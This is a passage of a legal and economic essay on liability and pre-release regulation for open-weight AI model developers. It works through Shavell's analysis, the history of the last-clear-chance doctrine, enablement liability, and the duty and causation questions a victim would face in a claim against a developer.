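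Another option is to charge the injurer for expected harm in advance. In an example from the 2005 survey, a company with $100,000 creates a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. It could not pay the full damages, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected loss. If the developer in the illustration had to pay the expected cost to other people at release, it would owe 70 without the safeguard and 35 with it, so it would buy the safeguard. It would also have a reason to compare publishing the weights with hosting the model. However, someone would have to estimate the model's expected harm, including the share of users who will misuse it, before anyone has used it.

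### The case for rules that apply before release

A rule that makes a safeguard a condition of release does not depend on the developer's wealth or on anyone finding the person who misuses the model. The developer must spend the 30 or keep the weights to itself. Shavell's 1986 paper recommends direct safety regulation for this reason, provided that injurers must comply before they begin.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Two favour regulation because injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued. The other two, who knows more about the risk and how much each system costs to run, can favour either. Shavell argues that the law already broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and imposing more direct controls on serious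 hazards to health and the environment.

For dangerous open-weight models, the first two considerations favour rules before release. The others are less favourable, because a developer usually knows more about its model than an official does, and a regulator has to check every release while a court acts only after harm. Checking an open release does have at least one practical advantage. The regulator can examine exactly the file that the public will receive, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it the day after an inspection.

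In Shavell's formal model, a regulator that cannot observe how dangerous each party is must set one standard for all of them, so safe parties spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Suppose that some open releases are the kind described above, while others are weak models with a tenth of the danger. The safeguard costs 30 for every release, but it is worth 35 for the dangerous ones and only 3.5 for the weak ones. A universal rule therefore gains 5 on each dangerous release and wastes 26.5 on each weak one, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 84% of releases are dangerous. A regulator that can tell the two groups apart, even roughly, can avoid most of this waste by applying the rule only above some level of capability.

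In Shavell's formal model, liability alone is best if injurers always face a suit and can pay in full. If they are very unlikely to pay, adding liability to regulation makes no difference. Between these extremes, using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability leads parties that know they are especially dangerous to do more than the standard requires. For open weights, this supports a modest set of compulsory precautions, together with liability for a developer that knew its own model needed more than these.

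Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of liability for advanced AI but argues that it cannot be enough by itself. Society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and the threat of liability gives them a reason not to look too closely or publish what they find. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation under which government bodies or credibly neutral experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. This matters particularly for open weights, because a discovery can protect every user only if the developer makes it before releasing the weights, which is also when the developer has the strongest commercial reason not to delay.

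Unlike insurance and taxes, pre-release rules make a developer pay for the safeguard but not for the harm that remains. In the illustration, a developer that complies spends 30 and leaves other people with expected costs of 35, so it may publish a model when hosting it would have been better. Shavell makes this point about regulation in general. Negligence has the same weakness, since a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining accidents.

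A developer can also be too cautious, because it does not collect most of the value that others get from the weights it gives away. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage companies from activities that are worth more to society than to the companies. In such cases, the state may do better to set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for companies that comply. For open-weight developers, reducing liability would often be better than removing it, since regulators will probably miss some dangers that developers know about.

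### Precautions that need not come before release

The argument for front-loading, which means moving precautions to before release, applies only to safeguards that work on people who would otherwise take no care. A filter published alongside the weights does not qualify, because those people can leave it off. In the illustration, if only the careful half of downstream actors use the filter and it halves their dangerous conditions, it is worth 10 rather than 35. It may still be worth supplying if it costs little, but the developer cannot count it as protection against the other half.

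The value of a safeguard can also depend on other developers. If someone who wants a dangerous capability can get it from an equally good model published elsewhere, removing it from one model mainly changes which model that person downloads. The marginal risk of the release is then small, and so is the value of the safeguard. Every developer can use this as an excuse by pointing to the others. This problem is a better reason for a rule that binds all developers than for any one of them to spend heavily on its own.

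Some safeguards also remove too much of a model's usefulness. The research and products they prevent count as part of their burden. A data filter that costs 5 to run but removes 40 of legitimate value has a total burden of 45, so it fails the test in an open release where it would prevent only 35 of harm. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. A court applying negligence can find that a reasonable developer would have left out a safeguard even though it would have prevented an accident.

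Finally, downstream actors can sometimes remove a danger at low cost. Suppose that care costs them 20 instead of 200, and that only one in ten fails to take it. A dangerous condition then costs 68 on average and the developer's safeguard is worth 6.8, so the developer can leave the precaution to them. But this depends on how many of them take care, as well as on the low cost. If half of them did nothing, the safeguard would be worth 26, even though care still cost only 20. A hospital that installs a chatbot will probably act on a warning that it may misstate a drug dose, so the developer can sensibly leave that precaution to the hospital. The warning would not protect against someone who wants to poison people.

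### Three questions for deciding what can wait

A developer, regulator or court can sort most precautions by asking whether anyone could add the precaution later, whether they would have reason to, and whether they could do it in time.

Some safeguards work only if they are in the copy an attacker uses. A responsible user can retrain a model to forget hazardous material, but this has no effect on an attacker's copy. Only the developer can keep the material out of the original weights. By contrast, a bank that builds a customer service tool can add its own checks on what the tool tells customers, and it knows far better than the developer what those checks should be.

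People who can add a safeguard may not do so. The bank has reason to, because it has customers, a reputation and assets that a court can reach. An anonymous person who uploads a version of the model with its refusals removed has none of these, and may have removed the refusals on purpose. Groups that handle the same weights can therefore differ in whether they add safeguards. In the illustration, m is the share of people who do not, and the larger it is, the more the developer should spend before release.

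Others may be able and willing to act but still be too late. A hosting platform can delete a dangerous modified model after someone reports it, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Software companies have good reason to repair flaws that a new model makes easy to find. If the repairs take three weeks and attackers would get the model on the same day as the companies, the developer has to give the companies those three weeks before it publishes the weights.

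If the answer to all three questions is yes, the developer can usually leave the precaution to others. If any answer is no, the developer should take the precaution before release, as long as it is worth its full cost. Sometimes no affordable safeguard will work on the people who cause the danger, and the developer can only choose whether to publish the weights. With the figures used here, it should publish them only if openness is worth at least 53 more than hosting the model, which is the difference in expected cost between the two options without the safeguard.

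## How the last-clear-chance rule arose and why courts abandoned it

Judges decided cases in which one careless party acted after another long before economists modelled them. For about a century, many English and American courts put the whole loss on the party that had carelessly missed the last chance to prevent the harm. Courts developed this rule for a different kind of dispute from those over open weights, disagreed about what it meant and have now largely abandoned it. It is therefore weak support for the argument that an open-weight developer should be excused because someone else nearly always acts later.

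### A pole in the road and a donkey on the highway

In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), Forrester had left a pole across part of a public road while repairing his house. Butterfield was riding fast at dusk and hit the pole, though there was still enough light to see it from a good distance. He sued and lost. Lord Ellenborough held that one person's fault does not excuse another from taking ordinary care for his own safety. Later lawyers treated the case as the source of the defence of contributory negligence.

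The case can also support a narrower rule. The torts scholar Fleming James, in *Last Clear Chance* (1938), points out that in the first English decisions on contributory negligence, from 1798 to 1810, the claimant had been careless after the defendant. Butterfield, for example, rode into a pole that was already there. An older principle, which James traces to medieval law, gave more weight to the order of events than to blame, and would have barred such a claim simply because the claimant's own act was the direct cause of his injury.

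For some decades, English judges were divided between the two ideas. In *Vanderplank v Miller* (1828), one boat ran down another that lay at anchor with its whole crew below deck. The moving boat may well have had the last chance to avoid the collision, but the judge ignored this and told the jury that carelessness on both sides would defeat the claim. In *Raisin v Mitchell* (1839), a jury found faults on both sides and awarded the claimant half his damages. The Chief Justice let the award stand. This was close to the modern rule of comparative negligence, but other judges did not follow his decision.

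In *Davies v Mann* (1842), Davies had fettered his donkey's forefeet and left it to graze on a highway, where Mann's servant drove a wagon and horses into it. Davies recovered in full despite his carelessness, because the driver could still have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. Baron Parke reasoned that otherwise a driver could justify running over goods left in the road, or even a man asleep there. Later writers read into the case a rule that the last chance to avoid an accident always decides who pays, as Abraham and White explain in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (2024), but the judges didn't say that. The phrase "last opportunity" probably came from John Salmond's textbook on torts, first published in 1907, and Americans called the same idea the last clear chance.

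### What the defendant had to know

A driver who sees a helpless person in the road has a clear chance to stop, but American courts disagreed about whether a driver who never looked had one. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, dealt with the problem in sections 479 and 480 of its *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law published in 1934. It kept both sections, with some rewording, in the *Restatement (Second)* of the 1960s.

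Section 479 covered a claimant who could no longer escape by taking care. The defendant was liable if they knew of the claimant's situation and had reason to realise the danger, or if they would have discovered it by keeping the lookout they owed the claimant. Section 480 covered a claimant who could still have escaped by paying attention. That claimant recovered only if the defendant actually knew of the claimant's situation, realised or had reason to realise that the claimant was not paying attention, and then carelessly failed to avoid the harm while still able to.

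| Claimant's position | Defendant saw the claimant | Defendant should have seen the claimant but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Could no longer escape | Claimant recovers | Claimant recovers in most states |
| Could have escaped by paying attention | Claimant usually recovers, if the inattention was apparent | Claimant recovers almost nowhere |

The lower row fits poorly with the name of the rule. James gives the example of a deaf man walking towards a streetcar track without looking. The motorman watches him for a long time and sounds the gong, but does not realise that the man cannot hear it. The car needs 40 feet to stop and the man can stop in one step, so he has the later chance to avoid the accident. Most courts nevertheless let him recover damages. If the motorman had been looking elsewhere, nearly all courts would have refused, even though the order of events would have been the same.

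### The railway that sent out a bad brake

Both sections required that the defendant still have a chance to act at the moment of danger. *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* is the leading case on defendants who had no such chance because of their own earlier carelessness. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, decided it in 1915, and it was reported in 1916.

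*Anderson v. Bingham & Garfield Ry. Co.* (1950), a later Utah Supreme Court decision, gives the fullest account of the facts used here. A man named Sands was a passenger in a wagon approaching a railway crossing. Neither he nor the driver seems to have looked along the track until they were too close to stop before reaching it. The motorman of an electric railway car saw the danger from about 400 feet away and applied the brake, but it was defective and the car ran past the crossing. A sound brake would have stopped the car about 100 feet before the crossing. The collision killed Sands, and Loach sued on behalf of his estate.

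The jury found that Sands had been careless too, so the estate could recover only if the railway had the last chance to avoid the accident. The railway could argue that it did not, because its motorman did everything he could once he saw the wagon. The company had been careless in sending out the car with a bad brake, but that happened before Sands failed to look, so Sands was the last to be careless.

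The Privy Council rejected the argument and held the railway liable. It reasoned that a company whose own carelessness had left it unable to take care in the emergency was in no better position than one that had the means to stop and failed to use them. If a railway supplies a good brake and its motorman forgets to apply it, the company is liable under *Davies v Mann*. Under the rejected argument, a railway that supplied a bad brake would escape liability if its motorman applied it at once, although the fault was the company's own and the motorman did nothing wrong. The law would then have treated the company with the bad brake more favorably.

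Salmond's textbook gave a simpler example, which James quotes. A drunk man asleep at the bottom of his cart cannot excuse a collision by saying that he had no opportunity to steer, because he would have had one if he had been sober. In law, a chance that a defendant would have had but for their earlier negligence counts as one they had.

### Why most American courts refused to follow

Most American courts that considered the point disagreed with *Loach*. The first *Restatement* required defendants only to use carefully whatever ability they still had to avoid the harm when they discovered the danger. In one of its examples, a traveller enters a railway crossing without looking and is helpless there when a train approaches. The engineer sees the traveller and does everything possible to stop, but fails because the railway has negligently let the brakes deteriorate. The traveller recovers no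 damages.

In the similar Utah case, a diesel engine was pushing fifteen freight cars towards a highway crossing at no more than ten miles an hour, at night in May 1947. The only lights on the leading car were lanterns held by the crew. A motorist drove into the train's path and was seriously injured. He argued that the engineer would have had time to stop if the railway had not broken a federal safety law by running the train with defective brakes. The Utah Supreme Court held that the jury should not have considered last clear chance, because the railway's violation, even if it was a greater wrong than the motorist's failure to look, did not come after it.

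The best argument for the American position is that *Loach* treats the two sides unequally. Sands had also disabled himself, because by failing to look he lost the chance to stop the wagon. If the railway is held responsible for losing the chance a sound brake would have given it, Sands should arguably be held responsible for losing the chance that looking would have given him. James thought the unequal treatment might be justified, but he could not find a justification in the logic of the last-chance rule.

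The Utah judges also quoted an earlier brake case in which a federal appeals court said that counting old mechanical defects would require railways to plan for other people's negligence, which the court did not consider part of their duty. The Utah judges agreed that a driver need not drive in a way that creates a last clear chance to rescue others. This reasoning is much less convincing today, because drivers and manufacturers often do have to plan for foreseeable carelessness.

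Some American courts followed *Loach*. Utah's own court had held a streetcar company liable in 1898 for the death of a deaf boy on a city street, when working brakes would have let the motorman stop. The 1950 court left that decision standing but confined it to streetcars in cities, where pedestrians depend heavily on working brakes. Another scholar, Fowler Harper, proposed a compromise: the defendant would be liable for bad equipment that prevented them from seeing the danger, such as a missing headlight, but not for bad equipment that prevented them from stopping. James saw no reason to treat a headlight differently from a brake.

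The American court refused only to exempt a careless traveller from the bar established in *Butterfield*. The railway was still negligent for sending out a train with bad brakes, and a careful traveller could still sue it for that.

### Three explanations, none of them satisfactory

Charles Beach, who wrote a treatise on contributory negligence in 1885, wanted courts to repudiate *Davies v Mann*. He thought little would be left of the contributory negligence defence if a careless claimant could recover because the defendant might still have avoided the accident, and he blamed the case for "endless floundering" in the courts. James thought Beach had the history backwards, because *Davies v Mann* followed the older idea about direct causes and the assumption that any carelessness must defeat a claim was newer.

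Other lawyers tried to reconcile the two rules through causation. William Wills argued in the 1880s that the person with the last clear opportunity to avoid an injury was its main cause. Courts often expressed this idea as "proximate cause", a cause connected closely enough with the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. On this account, the wagon driver had caused the donkey's death, and its owner had merely created the conditions for it.

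This account can't explain why a passenger hurt in a collision between two careless drivers could sue both, even if only one of them had the last chance to avoid it. The other driver's carelessness must also have been a cause of the collision, and it is still a cause when that driver sues for their own injuries. In a Colorado case from the 1920s, a passenger hurt when a streetcar and a train collided won a judgment against both companies. A court later decided that, between the two companies, the railroad had the last clear chance and should reimburse the streetcar company.

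In 1908, Francis Bohlen therefore abandoned causation as an explanation for the rule. According to Abraham and White, he thought the rule rested on an arbitrary legal idea of which act was nearest to the harm, and that courts had adopted it for policy reasons. Bohlen also distinguished a lack of "pre-caution" from a lack of "caution in the crisis", and many judges evidently thought the second was worse. The US Supreme Court likewise explained in 1927 that the rule rested on an assumption that the party with the later opportunity to avoid the harm is more to blame.

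That assumption is often reasonable. Someone who sees a person on the track and carries on has usually behaved worse than someone who forgot to look before stepping out. But James showed that the assumption fails in many cases. Suppose a pedestrian lost in thought wanders into the path of a streetcar while the motorman is counting fares. In Connecticut, the pedestrian's claim depended on whether the motorman could have prevented the collision after the pedestrian crossed the line of the car's overhang. A chance to prevent it a moment earlier didn't count, though the motorman was just as inattentive then.

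Under this test, a company could even escape liability by being more careless. If its motorman failed to look up when he should have, the company was liable if the brakes worked, but not if they were so bad that looking up would have made no difference. *Loach* avoided this result, but the majority American rule did not.

The third explanation was that the rule protected claimants from an excessively harsh defence, under which a slightly careless claimant could recover nothing from a very careless defendant. Last clear chance gave judges a respectable way to prevent this in some cases. James thought most people would prefer to compare the two faults and reduce the award accordingly, and that juries often did this whatever the judge told them. But lawyers still had to satisfy the formal rule to get a case to a jury and to keep the verdict on appeal. James called last clear chance "a transitional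 doctrine" and expected the law to move slowly towards comparing fault.

### From all or nothing to shared responsibility

Admiralty courts had long divided the loss when both ships were at fault, and Britain's Maritime Conventions Act of 1911 refined the method. By 1919 even Salmond, who had popularised the phrase "last opportunity", had concluded that no satisfactory rule could put the whole loss on one of two negligent people, and he preferred the admiralty rule.

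Parliament extended the principle to ordinary accidents in the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, so that a claimant's fault reduced the damages instead of defeating the claim. Suppose a claimant loses 100 and bears a fifth of the blame. The claimant gets nothing under contributory negligence, 100 under last clear chance, and 80 under comparative negligence. Once courts could reduce the damages, they no longer needed the last-clear-chance rule to keep a claimant who was partly at fault from getting nothing.

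In *Alford v. Magee* (1952), the High Court of Australia examined the old rule in the case of a motorcyclist who died after colliding with a car in a Melbourne suburb in 1949. The state of Victoria had since passed its own version of the British Act, but the new law did not cover earlier accidents. The trial judge had explained "last opportunity" to the jury, which awarded the widow and children £3,450. The High Court upheld an order for a new trial because everything important had happened within two or three seconds, and the evidence did not show that the car driver had any opportunity or advantage that the motorcyclist lacked.

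The judges went further and held that no rule of law could properly depend on who had the last opportunity. Salmond's formula had encouraged people to think that one party must always have had such an opportunity, which made little sense when two fast vehicles collided. *Loach* had made matters worse, because to fit that case into the formula, lawyers had to invent a "constructive" last opportunity, one that the defendant would have had but for earlier negligence. If courts count such opportunities, a great many negligent defendants will have had one, and little remains of the defence of contributory negligence. The High Court of Australia concluded that, after *Loach*, the formula faced the same problem it was supposed to solve.

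The judges still treated timing as relevant. They accepted that the two sides' positions may differ so much that it would be unfair to treat the claimant as the cause of their own harm. The defendant may have had a real chance to avoid the accident when the claimant had none, may have been "master of the situation" and chosen to run a risk, or may have carelessly failed to gain the control that their position should have given them. Each of these could matter, but none was a test for every case.

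In the United States, courts as well as legislatures made the change. The California Supreme Court adopted comparative negligence in *Li v Yellow Cab* (1975), a case involving a speeding taxi and a driver who turned across oncoming traffic. The court held that last clear chance had no separate place under the new system. According to Abraham and White, most American courts that have considered the question since comparative negligence arrived have agreed.

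Courts have abandoned last clear chance even in states that still bar claimants who are more at fault than the defendant, where the rule might have remained useful. Abraham and White suggest a possible reason. If such a state kept the rule only for claimants it would otherwise bar, a claimant who was 60% to blame could recover everything, while one who was 40% to blame would lose 40% of the award.

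The rule could also survive by accident. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *Last Clear Chance Rule* (1997) describes how the Canadian province adopted comparative negligence but left two sections in its statute that seemed to preserve the old rule. Under those sections, judges and juries could not consider whether one party could have avoided the consequences of the other's fault unless that party's act was clearly later and separate. This implied that if the act was later and separate, they could consider the question and put the whole loss on one side. Alberta's Court of Appeal called the rule "the dandelion of causation analysis" because nobody had managed to get rid of it. The court read the sections so narrowly that they added nothing to the ordinary limits on liability for remote harm, and it asked the legislature to repeal them.

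The Alberta Law Reform Institute agreed, repeating a proposal it had made in 1979 without success. It considered an all-or-nothing rule unfair in a system that divided losses by fault. If the rule's purpose was to identify causes too remote to count, the law already had a more flexible test. The draft amendment divided the loss even where someone else had failed to take an opportunity to avoid the consequences.

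### The mirror image that courts kept

Courts still use very similar reasoning against claimants. Under the doctrine of avoidable consequences, an injured person cannot recover for additional harm they could have prevented with reasonable care after the injury. The usual example is a patient who ignores a doctor's advice. Suppose a careless driver causes an injury that would have cost the victim 60 with proper treatment, but the victim neglects it and the cost rises to 100. The driver pays 60. If a court instead applied comparative negligence to the extra 40 and blamed the two equally for it, the driver would pay 80.

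Abraham and White describe avoidable consequences and last clear chance as mirror images, because the claimant misses the last chance to avoid the loss in the first and the defendant misses it in the second. They argue that consistency requires courts to keep both doctrines or drop both, but courts abolished last clear chance and kept avoidable consequences, apparently without noticing the connection. In 2022, the American Law Institute voted 36 to 33 against a proposal to bring avoidable consequences into comparative negligence.

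The Institute's text argues for keeping the doctrine on the ground that, after an accident, the parties usually no longer interact and only the injured person can decide whether to follow medical advice. This is a sensible reason to expect care from that person, but it applies equally to last clear chance. Once the donkey was on the highway and its owner had gone, only the wagon driver could prevent the collision. Courts now compare the owner's fault with the driver's, while most American states still make the injured person bear all of the avoidable loss.

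Cases about seat belts are even less consistent, because the claimant's failure to wear one comes before the crash but makes a difference only during it. Some American states ignore the failure, others deny recovery for any injury a belt would have prevented, and others reduce damages for that injury according to fault. Abraham and White found no principle that reconciles the law's different treatments of earlier and later wrongs, and they do not expect courts to develop one. Lawyers on appeal want to win their case and have little reason to raise doctrines from other kinds of case.

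### A developer that can no longer stop

The last-clear-chance rule has little direct bearing on open weights, because it settled disputes between a careless claimant and a careless defendant, and most people harmed by a modified model have not been careless. The rule did not decide whether an innocent victim could recover from two wrongdoers. The Colorado passenger recovered from both companies, and the last chance mattered only when one company sought reimbursement from the other. A developer in the streetcar company's position would have to seek reimbursement from whoever misused the model, who may well be judgment-proof. The developer's liability to the victim depends on other law, under which courts now usually ask whether the later wrong was foreseeable.

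Applied to open weights without regard to its purpose, the rule would put the whole loss on the last person who could have prevented it, usually the attacker or perhaps a product builder who left out a filter. The developer would escape liability however little it had tested the model. It would also have a reason to give up control early, because once it had published the weights, it could no longer be blamed for missing a chance to intervene, as it could while hosting the model.

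*Loach* supports the opposite conclusion. A developer that carelessly publishes a dangerous model may later say, truthfully, that it could not have patched or withdrawn the copy an attacker used. By analogy with the bad brake, that inability is no defence if the developer's own negligence created it. The majority American view helps the developer less than it might hope, because those courts were refusing to help careless claimants, and a careful claimant could still sue the railway.

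The analogy has limits. The defective brake in *Loach* benefited nobody, but publishing weights may do a great deal of good, and a developer that reasonably chooses to publish them has not been negligent merely because it gave up control. A court must therefore decide whether the release was careless before *Loach* is relevant. The railway's own car also struck Sands, whereas a developer's model usually does harm only after someone else has chosen how to use it.

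*Commissioner for Railways v Leahy* (1904), an Australian case that the High Court discussed in *Alford v Magee*, may be a closer comparison for a developer that had good reason to publish. A woman crossed a double railway line on foot just after a train had passed, and a second train coming the other way hit her. The driver could not have seen her in time to stop, which was not necessarily a fault, since trains cannot stop quickly. But the driver had not sounded the whistle, and the court held that a jury could find for the woman despite her carelessness, because she might have stopped if she had heard it. The railway had to take this precaution before the danger appeared because its driver could do so little afterwards. The comparison is weaker where people misuse a model on purpose, since a whistle only helps people who want to stay out of the train's way.

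## When an earlier wrongdoer answers for a later one

The last-clear-chance rule applied to claimants who had been careless themselves. When two separate wrongdoers harmed a blameless victim, courts in the early nineteenth century applied an equally blunt rule that only the later wrongdoer had to pay. They replaced this rule long before they gave up last clear chance, and under the replacement an open-weight developer may be liable for what strangers do with its model.

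### From the last wrongdoer to foreseeability

In *Vicars v Wilcocks* (1806), a man falsely accused a worker of taking a landowner's property. The landowner wrongly dismissed the worker, who sued the accuser and lost. Abraham and White explain that lawyers took the case to mean that only the last wrongdoer is liable. The rule seems to have appealed at first for its certainty, since it always picked out one person. Francis Wharton justified it differently in 1874, in the first American treatise on negligence, arguing that someone who intervenes independently, whether carelessly or maliciously, "insulates" the earlier negligence from a lawsuit. On that view, a developer could never be liable for a stranger's misuse of its weights, however reckless the release.

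Some courts had already held that a later wrong does not always excuse an earlier wrongdoer. In *Lane v Atlantic Works* (1872), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the first wrongdoer remains liable if the later wrong "ought to have been foreseen". In the same year, an English court refused to excuse a gas company whose carelessness had let gas fill a shop, although the gas exploded only when someone else walked in with a lighted candle. In *Clark v Chambers* (1878), the defendant had put a barrier across a road to keep carriages away from his grounds. Another person moved part of it onto a footpath, where a man walked into it in the dark, and the court held the defendant liable.

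Abraham and White point out that Wharton's justification helped end the rule. Once lawyers described the question as one of causation, courts could ask whether the second wrong was a foreseeable result of the first, and it often was. Lawyers now call this liability enablement, because the first party negligently made someone else's wrong possible or more likely. In a 1997 New York case, a school board was liable when someone assaulted a child it had left behind at a school fair.

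Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits the earlier wrongdoer's liability to harm resulting from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Leaving a child alone is careless partly because someone might attack her, so an attack does not excuse the person who left her.

The first party can still escape liability if the second had learned of the danger. In a 1962 New York case, a company sold heating blocks for warming people exposed to extreme cold. The label did not make clear that users must leave the insulation on, but the company ran a course that taught firefighters this. A firefighter forgot the lesson, put a bare block against a victim's skin and caused severe burns. The court held that the firefighter's negligence superseded the company's.

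### Lending a car and leaving the keys in it

Negligent entrustment is the clearest modern example of enablement. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend is liable to the person the friend runs over. The early cases mostly involved cars and young drivers, but courts later applied the rule to adults with known dangerous habits, such as drinking, and to borrowers with no close tie to the owner. Under section 390 of the first *Restatement*, a supplier is liable if it knew, or should have known from the facts it had, that the recipient's youth, inexperience or other characteristics made dangerous use likely.

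This rule fits a private transfer of weights better than a public release. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that considers its model too dangerous to publish and gives a copy to an outside tester without adequate checks. A malicious insider at the testing organisation then steals the model and uses it to do harm. The developer chose the recipient and could have investigated it first. A developer that posts weights publicly doesn't choose who gets them. It knows that some downloaders will be criminals but not which ones. The *Restatement*'s drafters thought that the rule might extend to people who sell things or give them away. Courts have generally not extended it to sellers, and they disagree about donors, whom a developer of free weights most resembles.

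A public release is more like leaving an unlocked car with the keys in the ignition, a situation that the legal scholar Robert Rabin grouped with entrustment in 1999. The owner does not know who will take the car but can foresee that somebody might. In a New Zealand case from the 1960s, a city council left a safe full of explosives in a quarry without fastening it down or putting up warning signs. Some boys removed the pins from its hinges, took the explosives home and gave some to another boy, who was injured when a detonator went off in his hand. The council argued that the gift had broken the chain of causation, but the courts awarded damages against it. Weights also often pass through several hands, and on this reasoning an extra uploader or two would not automatically protect the developer.

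### Why courts look back to the first party

*Proximate Cause Decoded* (Grady, 2002) offers an incentive-based explanation of why the law should hold the first party responsible when the second is more obviously to blame. Foreseeability alone does not explain this. One idea Grady finds in the cases is that responsible people should not create opportunities for irresponsible people to do harm. For example, an interior decorator who leaves a client's house for the day should relock the front door, because burglars do not take care on the client's behalf.

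Grady's later article, *The Free Radicals of Tort* (2004), observes that courts hold an irrational defendant to the same standard of care as anyone else. But they hold someone liable for encouraging another person's dangerous behaviour only if the other person belongs to a group whose members typically lack rationality. Grady argues that courts accept weaker incentives for people who respond badly to them in order to strengthen the incentives of people who respond well. The same logic supports asking more of a developer as the share of downstream actors who never take care increases.

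A ransomware gang ignores liability because it is unlikely to be brought before a court, not because it is irrational in the way a small child is. Grady's 2004 wording therefore fits such a gang poorly, but the decorator example covers it, since burglars can be rational too. In both cases, the threat of damages does little to influence the later wrongdoer but may strongly influence the earlier one.

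Grady also explains why courts sometimes release the first party. If the second party has a duty to the victim and can see the danger, making it solely liable gives it the strongest reason to act. In *Sinram v Pennsylvania Railroad* (1932), a tug carelessly struck a barge. The man in charge of the barge knew about the collision but loaded coal without checking for damage, and the barge sank. The tug's owner did not have to pay for the coal. In *The City of Lincoln* (1889), by contrast, a steamer hit a sailing ship, which lost essential navigation equipment. The sailing ship's crew did their best without it but ran aground, and the steamer's owners had to pay for the lost ship.

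A bank that knows a model gives dangerous answers and puts it into a customer service tool without checks is like the man on the barge. A small company that takes reasonable care but is misled by a defect in the model is closer to the sailing ship's crew. Grady thinks the argument for excusing the earlier wrongdoer is strongest when its negligence was a momentary lapse that it was trying to avoid. A release that a developer has planned for months is seldom such a lapse, although a single mistake in testing could be.

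Abraham and White found no principle that reconciles the law's treatment of successive wrongs, and they consider whether courts simply wanted a defendant who could pay. A service station that carelessly lets a thief take a customer's car, for instance, is more likely to have money than the thief. They find this motive plausible as history but reject it as an explanation, because foreseeability is a stronger reason for liability and because later wrongdoers now often have assets or insurance. The second point holds for most drivers and doctors but is much less convincing for an anonymous person who uses a modified model to commit a crime.

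They also find that foreseeability does not explain every rule. Under the doctrine of avoidable consequences, for example, patients who neglect medical advice bear the resulting loss, even if their neglect was foreseeable. Grady's approach can account for this, since patients already have good reason to look after themselves. It has more difficulty explaining why a driver who injures someone is also liable if a doctor's negligence makes the injury worse, since doctors are usually rational, insured and easy to sue. Grady explains such cases separately, arguing that someone who carelessly exposes a victim to another person's ordinary mistakes should share responsibility for them.

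Grady therefore does not offer a single principle either, and says that courts trade off conflicting aims. The disagreement matters less when someone deliberately misuses open weights, because the misuse is often foreseeable and liability does little to deter the people who commit it. Cases in which a competent business makes a mistake with a model are harder, and the two approaches may give different answers.

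### Duty to people the developer has never met

A victim who sued an open-weight developer for negligence would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The harm would also have to be of a kind whose risk made the release careless.

Under the general American rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk, even without a contract between them. But courts make exceptions for policy reasons, especially to protect ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan notes, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. By contrast, in *United States v Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Courts often refuse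 to make an exception where the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe.

A model is closer to the anthrax if it can help someone design a pathogen and closer to the car if it drafts ordinary emails, but most powerful models can do some of both. The developer could also argue that it distributed something useful, whereas the laboratory failed to secure something dangerous.

The duty is much narrower for people who suffer only financial loss or emotional distress. Negligence law may therefore give little help to children whose likenesses appear in synthetic sexual images, since they can suffer severely without physical injury. Ramakrishnan proposes filling part of this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. That rule would help a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning sales agent. It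 is less clear that the rule would help when a person deliberately directs the model, since the wrongdoing is then mainly that person's.

### A careless release and a careful one

A court judges a developer's care by what the developer knew or should have known before release. Suppose two developers publish models with similar abilities, and criminals fine-tune each model and use it to attack a water company.

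Before release, the first developer had hired experts to fine-tune its model for hacking. They found that the model added little to what people could already do with published models, and the developer had no reason to doubt them. The criminals succeeded with a technique that nobody knew about at the time. The second developer's own staff had shown that a day of fine-tuning gave its model dangerous new abilities. The developer ignored their finding and released the weights on schedule. The harm is the same, but the first developer was careful, so only the second was negligent.

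Many developers would fall between the two. A developer might have skipped an inexpensive test that any competent company would have run. That would be a breach of duty, but the victim would still have to show that skipping the test caused the attack. It did not if the test would have found nothing or the criminals would have done the same harm anyway.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a developer can be negligent simply for publishing a model's weights when no further safeguard is available. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law covers failures to take precautions, not the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that a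 developer should have kept its weights private.

A developer can restrict a release without keeping the model completely secret. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise the debate over AI openness for treating every system as either open or closed. A victim's lawyer could use that criticism to argue that the developer should have given weights to vetted researchers and API access to everyone else. If the narrower release would have kept most of the benefits and prevented much of the danger, choosing the wider one may have been careless.

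### Proving that the release made a difference

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of the claim. The victim must first show that the attacker used this model, usually without server logs. The victim must then show that the attack would not have happened if the developer had taken due care.

Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, illustrates the second requirement with a driver who speeds through a school zone at 45 miles an hour and hits a child. If the car left a 90-foot skid mark, the driver could probably have stopped in time at a lawful speed, so the speeding caused the accident. But if the child jumped from behind a bush directly into the car's path, a careful driver would have hit the child too. In that case the driver is usually not liable, even though the speeding was equally negligent.

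A developer can make the same argument if the attacker could have downloaded an equally helpful model elsewhere. This argument applies the idea of marginal risk to a single lawsuit, and it depends on evidence of what the other models could do. Even a small difference between the models could matter if it determined whether the attack succeeded.

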